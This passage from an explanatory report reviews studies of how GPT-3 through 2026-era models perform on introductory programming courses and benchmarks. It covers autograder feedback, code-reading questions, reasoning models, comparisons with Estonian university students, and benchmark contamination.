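GPT-3 scored about what a student would get by guessing, since many of the questions have three or four options. GPT-4 passed both courses. Its lowest mark was 77.1%, on the summary test of Python Essentials 1, where it got 27 of 35 questions right and needed 25 to pass.

GPT-3.5 failed both courses, but some countries use a lower pass mark. If the pass mark had been 50% on every test, it would have passed Python Essentials 2 and failed Python Essentials 1 by one question.

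The courses also have ungraded practice quizzes, which are easier. GPT-3.5 scored 85.7% on the quizzes in Python Essentials 1, almost 30 percentage points higher than on the tests. A teacher who tried it only on the quizzes would have expected it to pass comfortably.

All three models scored slightly higher on the tests of the more advanced course, so the order in which people learn these topics poorly predicted how well the models did on them.

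### Resubmitting with the autograder's feedback

In Practical Programming, students can use the autograder's feedback to revise a project until the deadline. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same opportunity. Each model wrote a program from the instructions and any starter code, and the researchers submitted it to the autograder. If the program fell short of full marks, they added the feedback to the prompt and the model tried again, until it earned full marks or returned the same program twice in a row. On the Auckland exams, Codex had started from scratch on every try.

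*Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 by Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example of autograder feedback working well. A program read data about books from a file but stored the numbers as text. The autograder's message was that the page count should be an integer. GPT-3.5 converted the page count and also the number of reviews, which had the same fault but was not in the message. It fixed the average rating after a second message.

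In another activity, the program had to extract area codes from phone numbers. With a made-up number, the relevant Python expressions give these results:

```
phone = "+1(813)555-0142"
phone[2:5]    # gives "(81"
phone[3:6]    # gives "813"
phone[:3]     # gives "+1("
```

Savelka and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually made good use of feedback that named the fault, but often failed when it had to work out the fault from the difference between expected and actual output. For example, it wrote the slice `[2:5]`, which starts one character too early. The autograder listed the items that were missing from the output and those that should not have been there. From this a programmer could see that the slice had to move one place to the right, but GPT-3.5 changed it to `[:3]`.

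With feedback, GPT-3.5's project score rose from 53.6% to 66.4%, and GPT-4's rose from 71.7% to 83.4%. GPT-3.5's first-try marks on the eight projects add up to 52.4%, not the published 53.6%. The two gains are similar in size, but GPT-4 had missed fewer points on the first try, so it recovered a larger share of them, 41% compared with a little under 30% for GPT-3.5.

*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) advises teachers not to compare students with a model's single answer if the students can use a model that revises its work.

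### Did GPT-4 pass the project course?

According to Savelka and colleagues, GPT-4's final project score "would almost certainly" be enough to pass, unless the course set a minimum for each project. They wrote that Practical Programming had no stable grading scheme, but in their earlier study they had used a scheme that required at least 70% in each of the eight units and 75% overall. The test counted for 20% of each unit's grade, and the project and a short written reflection counted for 80%. Under that scheme, GPT-3.5 passed four units and failed the course with 67.3%.

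The unit marks in this table come from a new calculation that applies the same rule to GPT-4. Like the earlier study, the calculation assumes full marks for the reflections, which a language model could easily write.

| Unit | Project, first try (of 95) | Project, with feedback (of 95) | Unit mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics and functions | 95 | 95 | 96.7% |
| Control flow, strings, input and output | 56 | 68 | 76.6% |
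| Data structures | 95 | 95 | 94.3% |
| Object-oriented programming | 93 | 95 | 100% |
| Software development | 14 | 42 | 57.6% |
| Data manipulation | 95 | 95 | 92.3% |
| Web scraping and office documents | 53 | 75 | 76.0% |
| Data analysis | 44 | 69 | 67.2% |

GPT-4 scored 82.6% overall, well above the required 75%, but it would have failed the course because it fell short in two units. The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-4 was "confidently passing the courses" is right for the two Python Essentials courses but too strong for this one.

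A student using GPT-4 could have closed both gaps with little work. In data analysis, one more correct test answer would have been enough. In software development, 24 of the project's 95 points were for activities the researchers did not attempt because those activities required moving files or typing commands outside the program. A student who earned 16 of those points by hand would have reached 70%.

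Other points in the software development project depended on information GPT-4 never received. For example, students writing tests can see a report of which lines their tests have missed, but GPT-4 got only an overall percentage. It also had trouble with small matters of style. It shortened lines of more than 100 characters when the feedback pointed them out, but could not shorten an 81-character line to meet a stricter limit of 79.

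After feedback, GPT-4's second-lowest project score was in control flow, which is basic CS1 material. On one task with loops and complicated printed output, it earned 18 of 35 points after 11 resubmissions. In one case it could not add a missing space in a printed table, even after feedback about the error. Codex and its successors had similar trouble with exact layouts on the Auckland exams.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a little help, although the abstract also says that it had "no human involvement". Instructions, starter code and answer together had to fit within 8,192 tokens for GPT-4 and about half that for GPT-3.5. To stay within these limits, the researchers submitted projects task by task, cut instructions that seemed unnecessary, and split some tasks further. Dividing up a large problem is part of what projects are supposed to teach, although the course had already done much of this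 for its students.

In *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, Geng, Pientka and colleagues (2023) treated ChatGPT as one of the students in a course. It passed with a B-, ranking 155th of 314.

### Feedback from a person

Feedback helped much more in a test of 184 smaller exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course at Brigham Young University. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises* (Piccolo, Denny and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT from January 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 139 exercises (75.5%) on the first attempt and 179 (97.3%) within seven attempts.

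The exercises ranged from simple calculations to reading data files and drawing graphs, and more than half had a biological setting. Most were short. The teacher's solutions to the exercises that ChatGPT solved had a median length of six lines. The five it failed came from the middle or end of the course and combined several skills. One of these was the final exercise, for which the teacher's solution had 61 lines, nearly twice as many as any other.

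An instructor with 25 years of programming experience wrote the feedback in this study, trying to respond as a beginner might. Of the 151 replies, 44 pointed out a logic error, 26 passed on an error message, 21 were about formatting, and only seven suggested a change to the code.

In another 42 replies, the instructor added no new information and either repeated the original prompt or asked ChatGPT to try again. This is close to drawing another program at random, as the researchers had done with Codex. Piccolo and colleagues found that repeating the prompt was often more effective than discussing the program. Part of the rise from 75.5% to 97.3% therefore comes from extra tries, but the study does not show how much. The automatic loop in Practical Programming allowed fewer extra tries, because it stopped as soon as a model repeated itself.

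The result also depended on the model. The researchers tried Google's chatbot Bard on 66 of the exercises, and it solved 50% on the first attempt and 68% within ten attempts.

The 97.3% is a score for homework only, so it does not mean that ChatGPT could have passed the course. The researchers left out the exams, which determine most of the grade and which students take under supervision without internet access. A teacher might also have found some of the code suspicious, because for 22% of the exercises ChatGPT used at least one technique that most students in the course would not have known.

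### Questions that contain code

Of the 530 multiple-choice questions in the three Python courses, 358 include code. All three models did worse on these than on questions without code.

| Kind of question | Number | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 172 | 53.5% | 77.9% | 91.3% |
| With code | 358 | 29.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| With code: predict the output | 110 | 25.5% | 48.2% | 78.2% |
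| With code: is this statement true? | 23 | 52.2% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| With code: fill in the blank | 13 | 38.5% | 84.6% | 92.3% |

The gap between scores on questions with and without code shrank from 24 percentage points for GPT-3 to 10 for GPT-4. But the questions with code may also be harder for people, so the gap doesn't show that code itself caused the models' lower scores.

GPT-4 did well at completing code, which resembles what language models learn to do in training. It did worse at working out what finished code does. It answered 13 of 23 true-or-false questions about code correctly, little better than guessing, though 23 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

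GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 67 of the questions that included code. Savelka and colleagues examined each wrong answer, sometimes changing the prompt and asking again, and attributed it to one of five likely causes.

**Several steps of reasoning (19 questions).** One question applies two replacements to a sentence and asks for the result:

```
s = "The things that make me different are the things that make me, me."
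s = s.replace(" different", ", me")
s = s.replace(", me", " different")
```

The second replacement does not restore the original sentence, although it looks as if it reverses the first. The first replacement produces "The things that make me, me are the things that make me, me", which contains ", me" twice. Python's `replace` changes every occurrence, so the final sentence ends in "make me different" instead of "make me, me".

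GPT-4 answered that the original sentence comes back. When it had to explain its steps, it incorrectly wrote that the second command replaces only the first ", me". But when the researchers asked about a replacement command on its own, GPT-4 correctly explained that the command changes every occurrence.

GPT-4 gave **inconsistent answers** to 14 questions, either changing its answer between requests or contradicting itself. One question involved a program that sorted earthquakes by magnitude, at a point where it had already handled all values of 6 or more. GPT-4 rejected the condition `not (mag < 5)` because it would include values of 6 or more, then recommended `mag > 5.0`, which also includes them.

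**Apparent purpose (13 questions).** GPT-4 sometimes answered according to what the code seemed meant to do. In one program, the line that prints the result is commented out, so Python ignores it, but GPT-4 answered as if the line would run. Students make the same kind of mistake when they overlook a `>` that should be `>=`. Guessing what someone meant is useful when a question is badly worded, but not when a teacher has included an error on purpose.

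For 13 answers marked wrong, GPT-4's explanation revealed another reasonable reading of the question. The researchers wrote that they might have given a student the point for a similar explanation on one of these questions. If all 13 answers counted as correct, GPT-4's score on questions with code would rise from 81.3% to 84.9%.

GPT-4 got eight questions wrong at a temperature of 0 but right at a higher one. Asking each question several times at a higher temperature and taking the most common answer might have avoided these errors.

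### An answer without any working

These scores probably understate what GPT-4 could do, because the prompt told it to give only the answer. A language model can use everything it has already written when it produces the next token. If it writes out the sentence after one replacement, it can use that result to work out the next replacement. It has no such intermediate results when it must start with the letter of the right option.

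An example from Savelka (2023), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4*, shows how much this can matter. In slightly simplified form, the program is:

```
try:
    text = input()
    print(int(text) / len(text))
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("Bad input")
```

The question is what happens if the user types 0. The program divides the number by the length of the typed text, and "0" is one character long, so the program prints 0.0. GPT-3.5 chose the error message, but it correctly explained the same program line by line, including the division, and could write the program from a description. A student who could do both would almost certainly have answered correctly. GPT-4 managed all three tasks, and GPT-3 managed none.

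Savelka and colleagues also repeated some of the questions that GPT-4 had failed, using a prompt that asked for reasoning. This corrected only some of the errors. It was a weak test, however, because the new prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could help only if GPT-4 went back and changed its answer.

### What reasoning models changed

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compared the same models with this reasoning set to high and to its minimum. The models had to predict a program's output without running any code, in 400 cases taken mostly from difficult programming contests. On the shorter inputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 93.0% of cases on high and 46.2% at the minimum. For the Chinese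 model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 91.5% and 19.2%.

These programs are much harder than CS1 exercises, and even the best model made errors on long runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score with reasoning fell to 77.0% when the input made the same programs run for longer. In one case, the program repeats a loop 1,002 times. CS1 questions rarely require tracing such long runs, because a student has to be able to trace the code on paper.

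Reasoning models also seem less likely to predict a program's output from its apparent purpose instead of its code. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) tested models on programs and on altered versions of them. On one set of list-processing programs, GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, predicted 99.3% of the outputs correctly for the originals but only 68.1% for the altered versions. In 28.5% of the altered cases, it gave the original program's output. The reasoning model o3-mini got 99.9% of the altered versions right and never made that mistake. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

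In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested 13 models on 60 multiple-choice and true-or-false CS1 questions, two for each of 30 known misconceptions about Python. One question is about a program that checks whether a list has any elements and whether the first element is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first check, but a student who thinks it always does both checks would predict a crash.

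All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 questions correctly. On the 27 questions that still made sense without answer options, they got 25 to 27 right when the options were removed. Some small models that can run on a personal computer did worse, and two of them got only 50 of the 60.

Another model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the 60 questions, and no students took them, so the questions may be easier than the tests on which GPT-4 scored 78% for predicting output. Still, they are designed around mistakes beginners make, and they include the true-or-false format in which GPT-4 had done little better than chance. Savelka and colleagues advised against "GPT-proof" tests because they predicted that newer models would soon overcome GPT-4's weaknesses, and the results support that prediction.

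### A reasoning model on a whole course

In *Teaching Introduction to Programming in the Times of AI*, Avouris, Sgarbas and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high the coursework from a 38-week introductory Python course at the Hellenic Open University, a distance-learning university in Greece. Four assignments together count for 30% of the grade, and a group project counts for 70%.

The model scored 38.4 out of 40 on the assignments, usually without a second prompt, although the questions were in Greek and some of the programs were more than 100 lines long. It lost marks for small oversights. One program asked the user for a record number, with no way to exit if there were no records. Another failed to read a data file because it did not check the file's character encoding.

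For the project, the researchers chose a card-matching memory game for one to four players and gave the model the three-page specification. It wrote more than 350 lines of code, but in the first version the game did not end when the cards ran out, and a match against the computer stopped after the first move. The researchers described these faults in ordinary language, received a new version, and repeated this until the game worked. The process took about two hours, and they wrote no Python themselves.

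They did not mark the project, which also requires a ten-page report and a separate report from each group member, so the model has no final grade. But it would have earned almost 29 of the course's 100 points from the assignments alone. If the pass mark were 50, it would have needed just over 30% on the project to pass.

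## Do models now outscore the students in an introductory course?

Codex ranked 17th among 71 Auckland students in 2021. Few later tests compared a model with students who had done the same work, but two studies of a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia did. *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) tested two chatbots on the course's assessments. The follow-up, *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, August 2026), tested five newer chatbots on the same assessments.

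Students must pass an introductory Python course first, so the Java course lies between CS1 and CS2. It teaches object-oriented programming, in which the programmer writes classes. A class describes a kind of thing, such as a laptop, by combining its data with methods, which are functions that use the data.

### Two tests and an exam

About 300 students take the course each year. Lepp and Kaimre used its two programming tests, worth 16 points each, and its final exam, worth 33, which together make up almost 64% of the course total. They left out the group projects because students choose their own topics and graders take each student's skill into account.

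In each test, students write a whole program from a detailed outline. One version describes a rental service, with a general class for rentable equipment, more specific classes for laptops and tablets, and a main program that reads the equipment's data from a file. Students have 105 minutes and may use course materials but no AI. They can compile and run their programs as they work. Compiling translates the code into a form the computer can run, and it fails if the code contains a syntax error. Graders give points for each required class, method and function, but a program that does not compile gets zero, even if the error is minor.

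The exam lasts 60 minutes, and students may not compile or run any code. It has 13 short questions worth two points each, many of them multiple-choice, and a six-point question that requires explanations. The last point is for a declaration of honesty, and the newer chatbots' totals add up only if they received it too.

Lepp and Kaimre pasted the original Estonian text into each chatbot without translating it or adding instructions, and marked the answers by the course's usual scheme. They gave each chatbot three versions of each test so that one unusually easy or hard task would affect the results less. For each exam question, they averaged the chatbot's marks over ten questions on the same topic.

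The totals in this table are a new calculation from the published scores.

| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) | Total (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, mean | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 | 54.90 |
| Students, median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 | |
| ChatGPT-3.5, first study | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 | 50.60 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first study | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 | 57.85 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 | 61.76 |
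| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 | 60.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 | 62.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 | 57.62 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 | 56.16 |

### The first study

ChatGPT-3.5 was free, and Tartu students had free access to the paid version of Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

On the first test, ChatGPT beat the students' mean by 0.04 points, but the median student scored 15.7, more than a point above ChatGPT. Some students' programs did not compile, and their low scores pulled the mean well below the median. All of ChatGPT's programs compiled, but on two of the three versions its score still fell in the bottom quarter of the class.

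ChatGPT was clearly behind the students on the second test, and it was again in the bottom quarter on the exam. Microsoft Copilot beat the students' mean on all three assessments. Its exam score was 0.2 points below the median, but both chatbots lost two points because they couldn't process an exam question that included a picture. A small part of those points would have put Microsoft Copilot above the median.

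Many of the lost points were for requirements that a program can violate and still work. The outline required specifying the input file's encoding, but ChatGPT never did. In the second test, some methods had to be private, so that code outside the class could not call them. The Estonian text expressed this indirectly, and ChatGPT made the methods public every time. Both chatbots also sorted a list in the wrong direction at least once, perhaps because they misread the Estonian for "non-decreasing". Lepp and Kaimre did not try an English translation, so it is unclear whether the language caused these errors.

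Other mistakes were about the code itself. ChatGPT scored 11.6 and 10.8 on the two versions of the second test that involved queues, and 14 on the version that didn't. On the exam, both chatbots got every question about stacks wrong. (Queues and stacks are lists that a program can add to or remove from only at particular ends.)

### Five newer chatbots

For the follow-up, Lepp and Kaimre chose the five chatbots that students in the course most often reported using. All were free versions except Microsoft 365 Copilot, which students again got through the university. The researchers marked only the first answer from each chatbot.

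All five chatbots beat the students' mean total, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. They also beat the students' mean in 13 of the 15 separate comparisons. Each of the two exceptions came from one program that did not compile.

Microsoft 365 Copilot scored 16, 16 and 0 on the three versions of the first test. Its average of 10.67 was almost four points below the students' mean and below the 12 points needed to pass. It made up for this by scoring 2.6 points above the mean on the second test and again on the exam. In the program that scored 0, Copilot tried to print a single quote by writing three in a row. Java encloses characters in single quotes, so a single quote used as a character needs a backslash before it, as in `'\''`. With this corrected, the program would have earned 15 points, and Copilot's total would have been 61.16 instead of 56.16.

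Claude scored zero on the second test because its code was missing an import statement, a line that makes part of Java's library available to the program. With that line added, Claude would have had full marks on all six programs. Its total would have been 62.95, the highest of the five instead of the fourth highest.

Two of the 30 programs failed in this way, which is a fair measure of how often an unchecked first answer is worthless. It is a weaker measure of how well a student with a chatbot could do, because the compiler reports both kinds of error and the line where it found them, and the student could paste that message back into the chat.

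Because of the two zeros, the result for Copilot and Claude also depends on which student figure is the benchmark. The students' three medians add up to 57.78, which is slightly more than Copilot's or Claude's total but at least three points below the totals for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. This sum only roughly approximates the median student's total, since different students may be in the middle on each assessment.

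ChatGPT's exam score rose by 7.2 points between the studies, from the bottom quarter of the class to above the upper quartile. About 1.4 of those points came from picture questions, which the older version could not attempt. ChatGPT no longer had trouble with stacks, and it answered every question about strings, files and lists correctly, up from half the marks. The older version, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022, so the models are further apart in time than the papers, although the follow-up describes the gain as a year's progress.

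None of the five chatbots scored as high on the exam as the top tenth of students. Stronger models existed by December 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, so the follow-up's scores probably understate what a student could get from a chatbot by then.

### How much the comparison with students can show

The median student score on the first test was 15.7 out of 16, so even a perfect program could beat it by only 0.3 points. ChatGPT-5.2 beat it by 0.05. The test can show that a chatbot does as well as a typical student, but not that it does better than a good one. The exam is a better basis for comparison because its median was more than five points below the maximum. It also didn't require anyone to submit a program, so one missing line couldn't reduce a score to zero.

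The programming tests put the chatbots at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt at an answer, while students could run their programs and fix mistakes. But the students had a time limit and were still learning the language. In the exam, they also couldn't return to earlier questions, and each student's mark depended on one draw from the question bank, while the chatbots' marks were averaged over ten draws.

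Both studies also use the same student results, so ChatGPT-5.2 outscored an earlier group of students, and a class in 2026 might have done better or worse. Class averages can shift for reasons unrelated to the exam. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the difficulty of 106 problems from 16 final exams in an introductory course at Peking University, all from the same teacher and set between 2008 and 2025. Students tended to do worse on the problems rated harder. But an exam's overall difficulty had almost no relation to how well that year's class did, and Yan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences between the classes.

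For these reasons, a lead of one or two points over a student mean shows very little. ChatGPT-5.2 led by 4.1 points on the Tartu exam, slightly more than one standard deviation of the students' scores. A lead that large is hard to explain by a weak class alone.

### Interfaces and abstract classes

The newer chatbots did worse on some short exam questions than on whole programs. Several of their mistakes concerned two features of Java that let different classes share a design. An interface lists methods that a class must provide, usually without the code for them. An abstract class is an unfinished class, from which the programmer makes complete ones. This made-up example uses both:

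```
interface Borrowable {
    int MAX_DAYS = 14;
    void borrow();
}

abstract class Equipment implements Borrowable {
}
```

The code is valid. An interface may contain a constant such as `MAX_DAYS`, but all five chatbots got at least one question wrong by saying it can't (Gemini accepted a whole number but not a piece of text). The abstract class may also leave `borrow` for a subclass to implement, but DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude each said at least once that the abstract class must implement it itself.

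The chatbots made these errors occasionally. On the two exam questions about interfaces, they averaged between 1.5 and 2 points out of 2. They also used interfaces and abstract classes correctly in most of their test programs, where the outline specified which classes to write and how to connect them. The exam questions were about what Java permits, including code that few programmers would choose to write.

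The chatbots showed a related weakness on the six-point question. One form of it asked for every word that could fill a gap in the code, and they often gave only one, such as `public`, when others were also valid. They still averaged between 5.05 and 5.73 points, and their explanations were generally good when the answer was right.

The chatbots scored lowest on picture questions, which asked students to match code with the window it draws on the screen. Gemini averaged 0.8 points out of 2 on these questions, and ChatGPT, the best of the five, averaged 1.4. In one case, a chatbot described a black square below a red circle when the picture showed the reverse.

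ChatGPT also repeated some old mistakes. It left out the file encoding in every version of the first test, losing 0.25 points each time, and made private methods public in every version of the second, losing a point each time. Gemini made neither mistake, although it was given the same Estonian text.

Larger collections of object-oriented tasks show a similar pattern with older models. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) scored 14 models twice, once on whether their programs worked and once on whether the programs also had the object-oriented features the task required. In Java, 12 of the 14 scored lower under the stricter marking. The first-try score of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell by 16 percentage points. A program can give the right output without the required classes, so tests that check only output can overstate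 how well a model has done an object-oriented exercise.

Design was harder still in *OODEval* (2026), which compared models with undergraduates at planning a program's classes. The average model did clearly worse than the average student. The best models came within five percentage points of the student average and passed it on some measures, but remained well behind the best students.

### Python questions for beginners

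The Tartu course assumes that its students can already program. For introductory courses, most of the recent evidence comes from collections of exercises that no group of students took under the same conditions as the models.

Brahman and Mahoor (2026), in *CodeEval*, wrote 602 Python problems and assigned 135 of them to a beginner tier. They tested 15 models in 2024 and 2025. Each score is a test-case average, so partly correct programs earn credit. These are five of the models:

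| Model and release date | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Functions | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 89.1% | 83.1% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 82.8% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 2025 | 94.4% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 89.9% | 77.5% | 58.9% | 79.3% | 65.2% |

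On the beginner tier, 13 of the 15 models scored between 89% and 94%. With only 135 problems, each of these scores has a margin of error of three to five percentage points, so the tier barely separates GPT-3.5 from models released two years later. Even Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, did about as well as GPT-3.5. The advanced problems separate the models much better, as the harder APPS problems did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

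The other two models, both from Cohere, scored 58.8% and 12.6% on the beginner tier. The weaker one, Command R+, scored 3.3% on problems that required a function and 50.2% on those that required a class. Nearly every other model scored lower on classes than on functions, so this result probably reflects the form in which it returned its code more than its ability to program.

The beginner tier does not exactly match CS1. The collection covers topics that many first courses leave out, such as logging and web requests. Brahman and Mahoor also found no statistically significant difference between scores on the beginner and intermediate tiers.

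An older collection, CSEPrompts 2.0, is closer to what beginners do. *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments* (Raihan, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) draws on 118 coding exercises from practice websites, 101 from online courses by Harvard, the University of Michigan and Georgia Tech, and 100 multiple-choice questions, also from online courses. It tests eight models, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

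GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did best on the coding exercises. All eight models did worse on the exercises from online courses than on those from practice websites, whose descriptions were less than a fifth as long on average. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 76% and GPT-3.5 got 54%. Four models with extra training on code got between 6% and 17%, and two of these scored below the 10% that random guessing would get even with ten options per question. Evidently, a model that could write programs could not always answer questions about them. Yeltekin's 2026 test showed that these figures are now out of date for the leading models.

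In *Cheating with AI*, Rytilahti, Puhtila and Kaila (2025) tested ChatGPT on every automatically marked exercise in a Python CS1 course at the University of Turku in Finland, worth 1,470 points in total. ChatGPT got 73.0% when the researchers submitted its first answers unchanged, and 75.6% when they fixed obvious errors. When they passed the autograder's messages back to the model, GPT-3.5 got 88.6% within three rounds, and GPT-4 got 99.1% with no fixed limit on rounds. Most of the missing points were for incorrectly formatted output. The models were already old when the researchers presented these results in November 2025. Turku students can resubmit each exercise as often as they like until the deadline, so even a student average from this homework would not show whether the students or the models program better.

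*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) reports results for models from 2026 on 200 entry-level Python exercises from a public collection. Anthropic's Claude solved 96.5% on the first try, xAI's Grok 89.5% and Google's Gemini 85.0%. After the models had a chance to correct their own programs, Claude solved all 200, and Grok and Gemini each missed one.

Python and Java are among the languages with the most public code, and models do worse in rarer ones. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), even the top three models solved far fewer homework problems in OCaml than models usually solve in introductory Python or Java. Part of the gap comes from problems that combined several tasks and from stricter marking, which covered code quality as well as correctness.

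The best models have caught up with strong students on much harder material. In February 2025, the newest models matched the top students on a Romanian university exam in advanced algorithms, according to *From Struggle (06-2024) to Mastery (02-2025)* (2026). Later that year, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. It had the same five-hour limit as the student teams, none of which solved all 12.

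## Could the scores reflect memorised answers or faulty tests?

Most of the recent scores come from public collections of exercises. The public text and code used to train a model may include those exercises and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a score just as reusing last year's exam would raise students' marks.

Seeing a test question in training raises a model's accuracy much more when the question is repeated many times. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, used published results from pairs of models trained on the same data, except that one model in each pair had also seen certain test questions a fixed number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, four copies by 7.5 points, 16 copies by 21 and 256 copies by 40. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the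 numbers may be quite different for code.

### Why CS1 questions are exposed

There are only so many short exercises about loops and lists. A teacher who writes a new question about counting passing marks has probably rewritten one already online in many versions. AI companies try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text, so reworded exercises get through.

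Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for equivalents of the problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises for entry-level programmers. An equivalent is a training example from which a model could learn to solve the problem, however different the wording. Every MBPP problem had at least one, although the search covered only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training. The standard filters together would have removed 0.57% of the equivalents.

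The researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on half of the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval, the set of short problems first used to evaluate Codex.

| Extra training | Trained half | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mainly with the problems the model had seen, as one would expect from memorization. Equivalents helped about as much with unseen problems as with seen ones, and they also helped on HumanEval. This pattern is closer to how practice helps a student. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

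A model's practice on similar exercises matters little to a teacher who wants to know whether students can get homework answers from a chatbot, since next year's homework will probably resemble those exercises too. It matters much more if the teacher wants to know how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

The Codex results suggest that the model hadn't simply memorised answers to the exact questions, but it could still have memorised answers to similar ones. The Auckland exam questions were private, and Codex did about as well on an unpublished version of the Rainfall problem, about apples, as on the published versions. But only the wording of the apples problem was new, and solving it still required a Rainfall program.

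### Problems that nobody can read

Some models have clearly memorized popular problems. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) took 20 old and 20 new problems from LeetCode, a website where people practice for programming interviews. They damaged the text in ten steps of increasing severity by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end. Then they gave the damaged versions to five models, all released before the new problems.

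At the three most severe levels of damage, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and new problems in none of 900. Four researchers with strong coding skills had judged problems this damaged impossible to understand. One text consisted only of "Given a signed 32-bit integ", yet all five models wrote the expected program, which reverses the digits of a number.

Memorisation can also lead models to wrong answers. A well-known LeetCode problem asks for the median of two sorted lists combined. The researchers wrote a similar-looking problem that asked for the median of each list and did not say that the lists were sorted. All five models solved the well-known problem instead. GPT-3.5 had made the same kind of mistake with the unusual rule in Simon's Rainfall problem.

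### A fall of 49 points on new problems

*Beyond Answer Engines*, a 2026 conference paper by Khan, Leal and colleagues about teaching data structures and algorithms, compared four models on 80 popular LeetCode interview problems and 100 contest problems from January to May 2025. The models' training data ended before the contests. Each model had up to five tries, with error messages after a failure and LeetCode's official hints from the third try on.

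The models solved 97.5% to 100% of the old problems but only 34% to 70% of the new ones, an average drop of 48.8 percentage points. Khan and colleagues took the high scores on the old problems as a strong sign of contamination.

| Difficulty | Old problems | New problems | GPT-4o, new | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new | Llama 3.2, new | DeepSeek R1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 15 | 22 |
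| Medium | 47 | 42 | 23 | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Hard | 18 | 36 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 |

(The counts for Llama and DeepSeek add up to one more than their published totals of 34 and 70.)

The new set has a larger share of hard problems, but that explains little of the fall. If the new set had the same mix of difficulty levels as the old one, and each model kept its success rate at each level, the average would have been about 55%, only four or five points higher. The difficulty labels are a bigger source of uncertainty, because a "hard" contest problem may well be harder than a "hard" interview problem. The study cannot separate this effect from that of memorised answers.

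The easy problems are the closest to CS1 exercises, and on these the scores of three of the four models hardly fell. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek together solved 65 out of a possible 66, but Llama solved only 15 of 22. The headline figure of 49 points is therefore a poor guide to how much contamination inflates scores on introductory exercises.

A fairer comparison uses problems from the same contest sites, published before and after each model's training data ends. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Codeforces and AtCoder. The average first-try score for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 fell from 47.4% to 37.0%, and on easy problems from 77.5% to 71.8%. Those falls are much smaller than 49 points, and contests becoming harder over time could explain part of them.

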